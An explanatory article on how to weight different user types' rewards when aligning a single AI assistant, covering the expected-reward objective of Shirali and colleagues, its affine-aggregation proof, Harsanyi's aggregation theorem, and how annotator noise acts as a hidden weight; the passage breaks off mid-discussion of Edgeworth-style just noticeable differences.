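# Average Reward Across User Types: Why Equal Weights Are the Default and What Could Justify Unequal Ones

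## The claim and the terms it uses

The expected reward across user types is a proposed objective for training one AI system to serve people who want different things. It belongs to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The typical case is a chat assistant that must answer everyone in the same way, even though some users like long answers and others short ones, and a joke that most enjoy may offend the rest. Someone therefore has to decide how much one person's liking counts against another's dislike, and the expected reward gives every person equal weight.

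In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for this objective and against its rivals. They give two reasons for having a single way of answering all users. An assistant often cannot tell what type of user it has, and on some matters, such as truth and safety, a common standard may matter more than catering to each person's taste.

### Rewards, choices and policies

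A reward is a number that measures how good an answer is for a person or group. Researchers infer it from choices, so it may differ from welfare, which is how well a person's life goes. The choices are usually pairwise preference data, in which an annotator (someone who judges answers for the developer) sees a question with two candidate answers and marks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which developers fit a scoring function to these comparisons and then train the assistant to give answers that score well.

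To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are a person's rewards for answers a and b, the chance that the person picks b is

Pr(b over a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(b) − r(a)))).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An advantage of one point raises an option's chance to 73%, and an advantage of five points raises it to more than 99%. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to everything a person rates would not change any predicted choice.

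A policy assigns a probability to each answer the assistant could give to each question. The goal of training is to maximise the policy's average reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy, usually the language model before this stage of training. A parameter β sets the size of the penalty. Under the best policy for this objective, the probability of each answer is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers with higher rewards become more likely, though seldom certain.

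Standard methods assume that one reward function fits everybody. Halpern and colleagues point out that this assumption treats a real conflict of values as noise around a shared truth. Shirali and colleagues drop the assumption and sort people into user types, which are groups of people who share, or nearly share, one reward function. In principle each person could have their own reward function, but there is rarely enough data to estimate so many. Each type chooses according to its own rewards, and the population's choices are a mixture of the types' choices. Even if every type follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general reproduce the mixture.

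The population share of a type, written p, is the fraction of the people counted who belong to it. With K types, the expected reward of an answer y is

R(y) = p₁r₁(y) + p₂r₂(y) + … + p_K r_K(y),

that is, population share times reward, summed over the types. It is the reward that a person drawn at random would get from the answer.

Shirali and colleagues give an example about summaries of a text, with three types of equal size:

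| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries tie for first place, and the medium summary, which nobody minds much, comes last. Strong preferences count for more than mild ones here, which is the reason to use rewards instead of counting votes. The goal is to maximize expected reward, but common training methods fail to do so. In this example, direct preference optimization, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, favours the medium summary.

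### The claim in three steps

The case for the expected reward begins with a restriction on how anyone may combine rewards at all. Shirali and colleagues hold that the aggregation must be affine: a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant,

F(y) = w₁r₁(y) + … + w_K r_K(y) + c.

The argument assumes that the problem should be well defined, meaning that every set of rewards consistent with the preference data should lead to the same best policy. The data determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule whose choice of policy depends on that constant would yield different assistants from the same data. This excludes some familiar rules, including max-min, which scores an answer by the reward of the type that likes it least, and Nash social welfare, which multiplies the types' rewards together.

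They then choose one of the affine rules, the expected reward, which weights each type by its population share and "emerges as a natural choice". All the other affine rules count some people for more than others, which they write "requires strong justifications and is rare in practice".

Shirali and colleagues prove the first step as a theorem, under mild technical conditions. They give the second and third steps one sentence each and cite nothing for either. The theorem doesn't support these later steps, because it leaves the weights open. Even a rule that gives one type a weight of 1 and every other type a weight of 0 is affine, so equal weights need a separate argument. The last step also combines a moral claim, that unequal weights need strong justification, with a factual claim, that people seldom use them, and either could be true without the other.

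*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) starts from a similar presumption but makes a weaker claim. It calls satisfying users on average "a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment", meaning alignment with people whose values differ. One can accept this requirement and still hold that a good assistant owes some people more.

Shirali and colleagues qualify their claim in the paper's closing discussion. They write that the choice of aggregation is "inherently a social and policy question rather than purely a ...", and that in certain contexts a policymaker might prefer to give disadvantaged people a higher weight to address inequality. This is one candidate for a strong justification, but they don't say how much extra weight it would support or who should count as disadvantaged. They add that in some cases it may be doubtful whether people have a reward function at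 all, and that one would then have to state the objective in terms of choice probabilities. They also see the trained policy as a tool for making decisions and warn against treating it as a statement of what the population wants.

The three steps of the claim are worded identically in the draft that Shirali and colleagues dated 16 February 2025 and in the preprint of 25 February. The abstract changed slightly, from "average reward" to "the average reward across user types". *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with the same abstract as the 25 February preprint. The abstract presents the average reward as the best objective and does not mention unequal weights. The sentence about unequal weights is in the body of the February texts.

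### Equal per person or equal per type

The longer phrase in the abstract is ambiguous. An average "across user types" could weight each type equally, whatever its size, or weight each person equally. These two rules can lead to different conclusions about what an assistant should do.

Suppose an assistant could switch from its current answer to a new one. Type A users are 90% of people and gain 1 point each from the switch. Type B users are the other 10% and lose 5 points each. With equal weight per person, the average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the assistant should switch. With equal weight per type, the average change is (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so it should not. If the assistant gave the two answers equally often before training, and β is 1, then after training it will give the new answer about 60% of the time under the first rule and about 12% under the second.

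Equal weight per type gives a tenth of the people half of the total weight, so each member of type B counts nine times as much as each member of type A. It also makes the result depend on how finely researchers divide people into types. Suppose they split type A into two groups that differ on some unrelated question. The score per type rises to (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1. If they split type A into six groups instead, the score becomes (6 − 5)/7, or about 0.14, and the option passes, although nobody has changed their mind. The score per person is 0.4 throughout. Since types are a way to cope with limited data, a rule whose result depends on the number of types seems hard to defend, unless there is reason to think the groups themselves have a claim to equal standing, as member states do in some federations.

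Shirali and colleagues mean equal weight per person. They define the objective as an expectation over users, call it "user-weighted", and object to other affine rules because those would weigh *people* unequally. One of their examples uses a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treat political leaning as the type, with 45% Republicans, 48% Democrats and 7% who lean neither way or refused to answer. Equal weight per type would give the last group, some 360 people, as much weight as the Democrats, who number about 2,450. In several of their other examples the types are of equal size, so the two rules give the same weights.

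Under equal weight per person, a minority can prevail over a majority when enough is at stake for its members, provided that a point of reward means the same for them as for everyone else. In another of their examples, a 90% majority slightly prefers the second of two answers (1 point against 0.5), while the remaining 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The first answer has an expected reward of 0.5 and the second has 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the minority prevails. With the new option above, type B would prevail once its loss exceeded 9 points.

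### Who is counted

The formula for the expected reward uses population shares but does not specify the population. It could be, for example, the annotators whose comparisons train the system, the people who use it, or everyone its answers affect. Halpern and colleagues distinguish the first two, noting that a reward model has to generalise from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users. Shirali and colleagues remove this gap in their formal setting by assuming that randomly drawn users label the data. Real annotators are seldom a random sample, and a skewed sample can change the weights without anyone deciding to change them.

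The choice of population can reverse the result even if everyone agrees on equal weights. The new option scores 0.4 when 10% of the people counted belong to type B. If the developer instead counts annotators, and 30% of them are type B, the score is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. The developer could also count everyone affected. If for every user there is one person who never uses the assistant but loses 1 point from the switch, perhaps because they receive the messages it drafts, the score is (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3. Each calculation gives equal weight to everyone it includes and zero weight to everyone else, so leaving people out is an extreme form of unequal weighting.

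A developer who counts only users must still decide how to count them. The developer could count each user once, or count each conversation, so that someone who asks a hundred questions a day weighs a hundred times as much as someone who asks one. Who counts may also depend on the question. Shirali and colleagues use the same population shares for every prompt in their objective. For a prompt about insulin doses, people who will never ask about them therefore count as much as diabetics do in determining the best answer, unless their rewards are the same for every answer. A developer could instead count only the people likely to ask. These decisions determine whose rewards enter the average, so a developer has to make them before applying equal weights.

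## Why the rewards must be combined as a weighted sum

A developer who has decided whose rewards count still has to combine them into one score for each answer. Two independent arguments lead to a weighted sum. Shirali and colleagues start from the limits of preference data, which show how much more a person likes one answer than another but not how much they like either. The economist John Harsanyi started from the way a rational decision-maker treats risk. Adding up people's welfare is a much older idea, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare took it for granted, while Harsanyi argued for it.

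### What choices leave open

Predicted choices depend only on differences between rewards, so no amount of data can determine which constant to add to a type's rewards. Each type has its own unknown constant, which may also vary between prompts because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt.

Some ways of combining rewards give results that depend on these constants. Suppose there are two types, A and B, and two options:

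| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 1, B plus 5 | Option 2, B plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Type B | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Lowest reward (max-min) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Product (Nash) | 3 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

With the original rewards, max-min and the Nash product both choose option 2. Adding 5 to all of B's rewards makes both rules switch to option 1, even though the data hasn't changed: members of type B still pick option 2 about 73% of the time. The unweighted sum gives a tie in both cases. With weights w_A and w_B, option 1 leads option 2 by w_A − w_B before and after the change, because the constant raises both options equally.

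Adding up the square roots of the rewards fails in the same way. Option 2 leads by 2.83 to 2.73 at first, but option 1 leads by 4.18 to 4.06 once B's rewards are 5 higher. Because this rule counts a gain for more when the person's reward is low, it is a simple version of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. The argument therefore rules out an ethical view as well as some unusual formulas.

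### From added constants to fixed weights

Shirali and colleagues formalize and prove this observation in Proposition 3.1. Let r be the list of all types' rewards for one answer, and let f be a rule that turns r into a single score. They require f to rank answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. They also assume there are enough possible answers for the rewards to take any value within some interval.

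Take two answers with reward lists r₁ and r₂, and let c be a list of constants, one for each type. Adding c to both lists leaves the data unchanged, so it should leave the comparison unchanged too. The proof expresses this by making the gap between the scores depend only on the gap between the rewards:

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁),

where ψ is some function still to be found. Now choose c = −r₁. The left side becomes f(r₂ − r₁) − f(0), which means that f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r) for every list r. Finding ψ is therefore enough to find f.

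Next, raise the rewards from r to r + d. By the first equation the score goes up by ψ(d). By the second it goes up by ψ(r + d) − ψ(r). The two must agree, so

ψ(r + d) = ψ(r) + ψ(d).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting d = r gives ψ(2r) = 2ψ(r), and repeating the step gives ψ(nr) = nψ(r) for any whole number n. The same relation then holds for fractions, and if f is continuous or monotonic it holds for all numbers. (Without such a condition the equation has other solutions, but they are so erratic that nobody would use them as a score.) With two types, the list (r_A, r_B) is r_A times (1, 0) plus r_B times (0, 1). Hence

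ψ(r) = w_A r_A + w_B r_B,

where w_A is ψ(1, 0) and w_B is ψ(0, 1). Adding the constant f(0) gives the affine form.

### Where the proof needs care

The first equation of the proof is a stronger condition than a stable ranking. For example, suppose a rule scores each answer by exp(w_A r_A + w_B r_B). Adding constants to the rewards multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the ranking doesn't change. But the exponential is not affine, and the gap between two scores changes. Taken literally, the proposition is therefore too strong. For a continuous rule, a stable ranking implies a weighted sum only up to an increasing transformation. This is because two reward lists that tie still tie after any shift, so ties run along parallel straight lines (or planes, with more types), as they do for a weighted sum.

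Shirali and colleagues' own requirement already supplies the repair. They want the optimal *policy* to stay the same when the constants change, and a policy can change even when the ranking of answers does not. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β), so the relative probability of two answers depends on the gap between their scores. That gap must therefore stay the same too, which gives the equation missing from the proof.

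Suppose type A gives option 1 a reward of 2 and option 2 a reward of 0, while type B gives both options 0. The two types are equally common, β is 1, and the reference policy picks each option with equal probability. A policy trained on the average reward picks option 1 with probability 73%, and one trained on the exponential of that average picks it with probability 85%. Adding 2 to all of B's rewards leaves the first probability at 73% but raises the second to 99%.

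If a system always gives the top-scoring answer, its developer doesn't need the affine form, because any increasing transformation of a weighted sum has the same top-scoring answer. This matters little for the dispute about weights, since either way one point of reward for type A trades against a fixed amount of reward for type B, whatever their reward levels.

A more serious limitation is that the proposition covers only rules that score an answer from the types' rewards for that answer alone. Shirali and colleagues mention an exception in a footnote, the normalised Borda count, which scores an answer by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This chance depends only on reward differences, so the added constants cancel and the ranking is stable, although the rule isn't a weighted sum. Direct preference optimization, the training method that favoured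 the medium summary, produces the same ranking with enough data.

They object to the Borda count because its result depends on which alternatives the researchers happen to sample. In their example, two user types are equally common. Type A rates three answers 6, 1 and 4, and type B rates them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, with 5 points against 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. Under the Borda count, the second answer beats the first if 2% of the sampled alternatives are copies of the third answer, but loses to it if 4% are. This sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives is a good reason to distrust the Borda count, but it is separate from the argument about constants, and the case for a weighted sum needs both.

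The argument also doesn't settle the sign of the weights. Adding constants to the rewards doesn't change how the rule r_A − r_B ranks options, even though this rule counts everything type B likes as a defect. Excluding it requires the Pareto condition, that an option better for everyone ranks higher. An answer that gives A one more point and B two more is better for both, but it lowers r_A − r_B by 1. The Pareto condition rules out negative weights and requires at least one positive weight, but it permits zeros. A stronger version, under which an option also ranks higher if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, makes every weight positive. Shirali and colleagues' proof can assume either monotonicity or continuity. Continuity doesn't exclude negative weights, but monotonicity does if it means that the score never falls when a reward rises.

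The proof also assumes that each choice is labeled with the chooser's type. The data determine each type's rewards up to a constant only if they include these labels. Many more sets of rewards fit anonymous data. Shirali and colleagues prove elsewhere in the paper that no method can learn the ranking by expected reward from anonymous data, so the same stability requirement would rule out their own objective.

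### An older theorem about sums

Economists had proved a closely related result decades earlier. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that a few conditions single out the unweighted sum of utilities. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) gives a short proof of a stronger version. It assumes the Pareto condition, that the ranking stays the same when people swap utilities (anonymity), and that it stays the same when a constant is added to each person's utilities, even if the constant differs from person to person. It doesn't need the 1977 theorem's further condition that the ranking stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by a common factor.

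For two people, the utilities (5, 1) and (2, 4) have the same total, and the proof shows that they must tie. By anonymity, (2, 4) is as good as (4, 2), so we can compare (5, 1) with (4, 2) instead. Subtracting 4 from the first person's utilities and 1 from the second's leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally good by anonymity. Since subtracting constants doesn't change the ranking, (5, 1) and (2, 4) tie as well. The same procedure works for any two lists with equal totals and any number of people. If one list has a larger total, spreading the surplus equally over the people in the other list makes the two tie. By the Pareto condition, the other list was worse before the surplus was added.

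This theorem is stated for rankings, so it avoids the difficulty with the exponential. It also doesn't require continuity. However, it assumes anonymity, which Shirali and colleagues do not, and this assumption makes the weights equal. Swapping two people's utilities only makes sense if a point of utility means the same for both. Blackorby and colleagues can suppose this because their utilities measure lifetime well-being in a common unit, but rewards inferred from choices are not guaranteed to have one.

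### What a common zero point would change

All of these results depend on being free to add a *different* constant to each person's utility. If everyone's zero were fixed, we would lose that freedom, and the excluded rules could become admissible again. Blackorby and colleagues mention a rule that counts negative utilities more heavily than positive ones, which requires a meaningful zero. In their treatment of population ethics, a utility of zero means that a life is neutral for the person who lives it.

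For a chat assistant, a natural zero might be an outside option such as declining to answer. Annotators can compare a refusal with other answers, so we can infer from their choices how much each type gains over a refusal. Suppose that in the table above both types give a refusal 0. Adding 5 to all of B's rewards raises B's reward for a refusal to 5 as well, so B's gains are still 1 and 2. Max-min and the Nash product, applied to these gains, choose option 2 whatever constants the researcher adds. If B instead disliked refusals enough to give them −5 on the original scale, the gains would be 6 and 7 and both rules would choose option 1, but we could detect that dislike from B's choices.

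Such a rule refers to a second answer, the refusal, so it falls outside the proposition, as the Borda count does. But it doesn't share the Borda count's defect, because the baseline is the same whatever alternatives the researchers sample. This seems to be the weakest point in the exclusion of max-min and Nash. However, the data cannot justify treating the two zeros as equal, which max-min requires because it compares the types to find which has less. A refusal may leave a person in distress much worse off than someone who wanted a joke. The Nash product needs only each type's own baseline.

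Putting everyone's rewards in the same range does not fix the zero. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a family of rules from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to combine individually learned rewards. It assumes that everyone's rewards lie between −R and R for some number R. If R is 10, both versions of the table satisfy this assumption, and max-min still gives two different answers. The bound only helps if each type reaches it, for instance if the developer sets everyone's worst possible answer to −R. That is a substantive assumption, because a person who finds every answer tolerable then gets the same lowest score as one who finds some of them unbearable.

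Once levels of utility are comparable, the case for a sum needs other support. In a 1978 theorem described by Blackorby and colleagues, Eric Maskin derived the sum for three or more people when the only arbitrary choices in measuring utility are a zero and a unit common to everyone. Besides anonymity and a strong Pareto condition, the theorem requires continuity and a form of separability, meaning that people who are unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. In the same year, Robert Deschamps and Gevers dropped continuity and added a mild condition against favouring the better off, which left two possibilities. One is a ranking that agrees with the sum whenever the totals differ. The other is leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and moves to the next-worst-off if there is a tie. Leximin, a refined form of max-min, therefore satisfies nearly all the conditions that lead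 to the sum.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) concerns lotteries and doesn't depend on data. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a policy that gives different answers with different probabilities is a lottery.

The theorem has three premises, as Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets them out:

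- For each person, the ranking of lotteries as better or worse for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last premise is an ex ante Pareto condition, called "ex ante" because it compares people's prospects before the outcome is known. The axioms in the other two premises require a consistent ranking of lotteries that also satisfies independence and continuity. *Independence* means that if lottery p is better than lottery q, then mixing p with a third lottery is better than mixing q with it in the same proportions. *Continuity* means that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. John von Neumann and Oskar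 Morgenstern proved that any ranking with these properties orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function, called a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

From the premises it follows that the overall value of a lottery is a weighted sum of its expected utilities for the individuals, plus a constant:

V = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_K u_K.

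Suppose three possible outcomes give two people utilities of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). A coin toss between the first two gives each person an expected utility of 2, so for each it is exactly as good as (2, 2). By the Pareto premise, the toss and (2, 2) are then equally good overall. The overall ranking also follows expected utility, so the value of the toss is the average of the values of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The value of (2, 2) must therefore be halfway between those two values. Max-min violates this because it scores (2, 2) as 2 and the other two outcomes as 0.

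The general proof repeats this step for all mixtures. Under the Pareto premise, overall value depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries in any proportion mixes these lists in the same proportion. It must also mix the overall values in that proportion, so overall value must be an affine function of the list.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) states the theorem with a weaker Pareto premise, which applies only when everyone is indifferent between two options. The weighted sum still follows, but the weights can be negative. Pitis prefers this version because it allows for a sociopath whose wishes ought to count against an option.

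Someone who cares about equality may well think (2, 2) is better than the coin toss, which is certain to leave one person with everything. Greaves notes that those who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the ex ante Pareto premise. Others reject expected utility theory for the overall ranking. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected that tossing a coin for an indivisible good can be fairer than giving it outright to one of two people, even though the independence axiom implies that a mixture of two equally good outcomes is no better than either.

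Even if we accept its premises, the theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, so multiplying a person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the overall ranking unchanged. Harsanyi could write his result as an unweighted sum only because we can always choose units that make every weight 1. Greaves accepts that the theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark (2012, first published in 1991) likewise describes it as an axiomatization of "weighted utilitarian" rules. He describes Harsanyi's second theorem, about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone, the same way.

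### Whether the utilities measure welfare

The best-known objection to Harsanyi comes from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark. They accept that overall value is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities but deny that this amounts to utilitarianism, which sums *welfare*. The utilities represent how a person's prospects compare when there is risk. They rank outcomes in the same order as the person's welfare does, but they need not measure how much better one outcome is than another.

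Suppose that three outcomes give a person welfare of 0, 25 and 100, and that 25 for certain is exactly as good for that person as an even chance of 0 or 100. The utility of the middle outcome must then be halfway between the other two. The utilities could be 0, 5 and 10, for example, which are the square roots of the welfare levels. If everyone is like this, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is a sum of square roots of welfare. That is a kind of prioritarianism, whereas a utilitarian would sum welfare itself.

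In 1976 Sen explained, through an imagined dialogue, that his welfare numbers reflected his own views of people's welfare levels and the gaps between them, and that he didn't expect them to match anybody's observed behaviour. Harsanyi disagreed in a 1977 rejoinder, arguing that anyone who accepts the axioms ends up maximising a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and that refusing to call those utilities welfare only disguises one's utilitarianism.

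The objection to Harsanyi depends on "welfare" already referring to a definite quantity, so that one gain can be twice as large as another. Greaves defends him by suggesting that early utilitarians used the word without settling on any one scale. If so, von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is one legitimate way to make the word precise, and Harsanyi defended the original doctrine as well as anyone could ask. She calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she is more tentative about whether the word really was indeterminate. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a different defense, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He concedes that it correctly identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds it inadequate on normative grounds.

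Greaves's reply is a persuasive defence of Harsanyi against the charge of a blunder, but it gives less help to a developer who already has a definite set of rewards and wants to know whether to add them up. Bradley-Terry rewards come from how consistently people choose one answer over another, while von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities come from comparisons between lotteries. Nothing ensures that the two match. Someone may choose between three answers exactly as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 predict and still much prefer a guarantee of the middle answer to an even chance of the other two. Pairwise comparisons between single answers would not reveal this. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding up Bradley-Terry rewards only if we also assume that people rank lotteries by their expected reward. Proposition 3.1 reaches the same formula without that assumption, but it rests on what the data can identify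 and offers no moral reason for adding anything up.

### When people differ in beliefs or patience

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to events. Suppose two people, A and B, consider a bet on the weather. If it rains, A gains 1 and B loses 2. If it stays dry, A loses 2 and B gains 1. A is 90% sure of rain and B is 90% sure of dry weather, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Both want the bet, so by the Pareto premise it should be accepted. But their total change is −1 in either case, so a planner who maximises the equally weighted sum rejects the bet, however likely the planner thinks rain is.

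Pitis acknowledges that the theorem fails when people's preferences rest on different probabilities, and proposes applying one set of probabilities, such as the aggregating system's, to everyone's preferences. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and d'Aspremont, who similarly hold that people's tastes deserve deference but their empirical beliefs do not. Using one set of probabilities makes the weighted sum valid again, but the planner may then refuse something that everyone asks for. It also requires separating tastes from beliefs, which would be difficult with ordinary preference data, where an annotator may prefer a medical answer only because they are mistaken about what the treatment does.

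Differences in patience cause a separate problem, which Pitis illustrates with one agent that has two objectives. Play is worth 0.5 a day and work 0.3. A day's delay halves the value of play but reduces that of work by only a tenth. Adding up the discounted values gives:

| Plan | Value seen from today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
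| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and again prefers to play first, so it never works, which is the worst of the four plans. Today, the agent counts tomorrow's work at 0.9 of its full value and tomorrow's play at only 0.5. When tomorrow comes, it counts both in full. So the weights it gives to the same day's work and play change as the day approaches.

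Pitis proves that no choice of constant weights avoids this in general. Besides Harsanyi's conditions, the proof assumes dynamic consistency, which means that the agent ranks tomorrow's options the same way today as it will tomorrow. The combined objective must then discount the future at the same rate as every objective with a non-zero weight, which is impossible if their rates differ. The objective of Shirali and colleagues avoids this problem because it scores one answer at a time. The problem would arise for a household robot, another of Pitis's examples, that plans months ahead for a couple when one partner is more patient than the other. Pitis's solution is to let rewards depend on what has already happened, which requires one extra parameter for each objective. In the earlier example, the agent would earn nothing for playing a second day.

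## What equal weights are equal in

Two developers can agree to add up rewards with equal weights and still disagree about which answer is best if they measure rewards in different units. As with Harsanyi's utilities, doubling all of type B's rewards has the same effect on the sum as doubling B's weight. So saying that A and B have equal weights means nothing until someone specifies what one point of reward stands for. A change of unit scales every difference between B's rewards, whereas an added constant cancels when the sums for two options are compared.

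### Choice noise as a hidden weight

The Bradley-Terry model gives rewards a common unit. Shirali and colleagues apply the same choice formula to every user type, so an option with a reward one point higher than another's has a 73% chance of being chosen over it, whichever type is choosing. A one-point advantage represents the same amount of welfare for everyone only if people with the same amount at stake choose equally consistently.

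To see what happens if they don't, give each type u a consistency k_u and let its choices depend on its welfare W_u:

Pr(b over a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k_u(W_u(b) − W_u(a)))).

Members of a type with a high k_u pick the better option almost every time, even when the gap is small. If k_u is zero, they toss a coin. The formula contains k_u and the welfare gap only as a product, so the rewards that a researcher infers from the choices are k_uW_u, plus the usual constant. The expected reward is then

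R(y) = p₁k₁W₁(y) + … + p_K k_K W_K(y) + constant,

which weights each person's welfare by the consistency of their type.

More data of the same kind cannot separate annotators' consistency from the size of the reward differences between items. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that if a simulated annotator labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the noise lowers that to 75%, exactly as halving the difference in quality between the two items would. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in games, whose predicted behaviour does not change when their rewards and noise are multiplied by the same number. Researchers therefore need an assumption from outside the data. For example, the model in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025)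 describes annotators' consistency by a function with one component known in advance, which is needed to distinguish consistency from reward differences.

Shirali and colleagues' example against the Borda count shows how much can depend on this, even without its third option. Type A's rewards for options 1 and 2 are 6 and 1, and type B's are 3 and 9. Option 2 has the higher average because choosing it over option 1 gains B 6 points and loses A only 5.

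Now suppose B chooses twice as consistently as A for the same difference in welfare. B's rewards are then twice B's welfare, so B loses 3 in welfare from option 1. A still loses 5 from option 2, so option 1 has the higher average welfare, 3.75 against 2.75. If β is 1 and the reference policy picks each option half the time, an assistant trained on average reward gives option 2 in 62% of cases. One trained on average welfare would give option 1 in 73% of cases.

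B only has to be more than 1.2 times as consistent as A, not twice, for the result to change, since 6/1.2 = 5. The rewards in this example also depend on very rare choices. A would pick the worse option about 7 times in 1,000 and B about 2 or 3 times, and a little carelessness on A's part could account for the difference.

Shirali and colleagues double the noise for both types in this example, with all three answers included. They note that direct preference optimization then reverses its ranking of options 1 and 2, while the optimal policy stays the same. They take the true rewards as given. A developer who instead inferred rewards from the noisier choices would find all of them halved, which also wouldn't change the order of the averages. The order can change if the noise differs between types.

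There is good reason to expect that it does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists expertise and attention among the ways annotators differ, and says researchers often model this variation with a separate consistency parameter for each annotator. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets this parameter as the annotator's commitment to the task, where the lowest value means random labelling. On that interpretation, averaging the inferred rewards gives diligent people more weight than careless ones. Asking for scores doesn't solve this, because some annotators stretch a 0–100 scale and others compress it (*PEBS*, 2026).

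How consistently a person prefers one answer to another can be a poor guide to how much the choice matters to them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare an answer that avoids an obvious spelling mistake with one that avoids dangerous medical advice. People would pick the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats both improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better of two answers, collecting more than 25,000 judgements. Rewards trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with 56% less squared error than rewards trained on plain comparisons. This test somewhat favours the payment data, since the rewards had to predict payments, but it suggests that choice frequencies miss much of what people say about importance.

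The same ambiguity affects studies of how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's own choices in four datasets. In the data on kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, participants differed mostly in the magnitude of their preferences. A participant whose fitted preferences are twice as large may care twice as much about who gets a kidney, or may have answered twice as consistently.

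### Counting just noticeable differences

One response is to accept consistency as the right weight. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed something close to this in 1881, writing that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Psychologists define a *just noticeable difference* as the smallest difference that a person detects with a given reliability, usually 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person of any type picks the better option 75% of the time when the gap in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1 points. An equal average of Bradley-Terry rewards therefore counts every just noticeable difference equally, and anyone who treats it as average welfare has adopted Edgeworth's unit. In the example, B would lose about 5.5 just noticeable differences from option 1, and A would lose about 4.6 from option 2.

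Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive Edgeworth's rule from a condition on social preferences. They start from a 1956 observation by R. Duncan Luce about sugar in coffee. Nobody can taste one extra grain, so a person is indifferent between n grains and n + 1 for every n, but few people are indifferent between no sugar and a great deal of it. Luce's model allows for this by saying that person i prefers x to y only if

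u_i(x) − u_i(y) > δ_i,

where δ_i is the person's threshold. Multiplying u_i and δ_i by the same number leaves all choices unchanged, and it also leaves unchanged the number of thresholds that fit between two options. We can compare this number across people without knowing anyone's scale.

The main axiom is called Consistency (in a sense unrelated to noise). If everyone else's goods stay the same, society prefers x to y exactly when person i does. So if person i can't tell x from y, society is indifferent between them.

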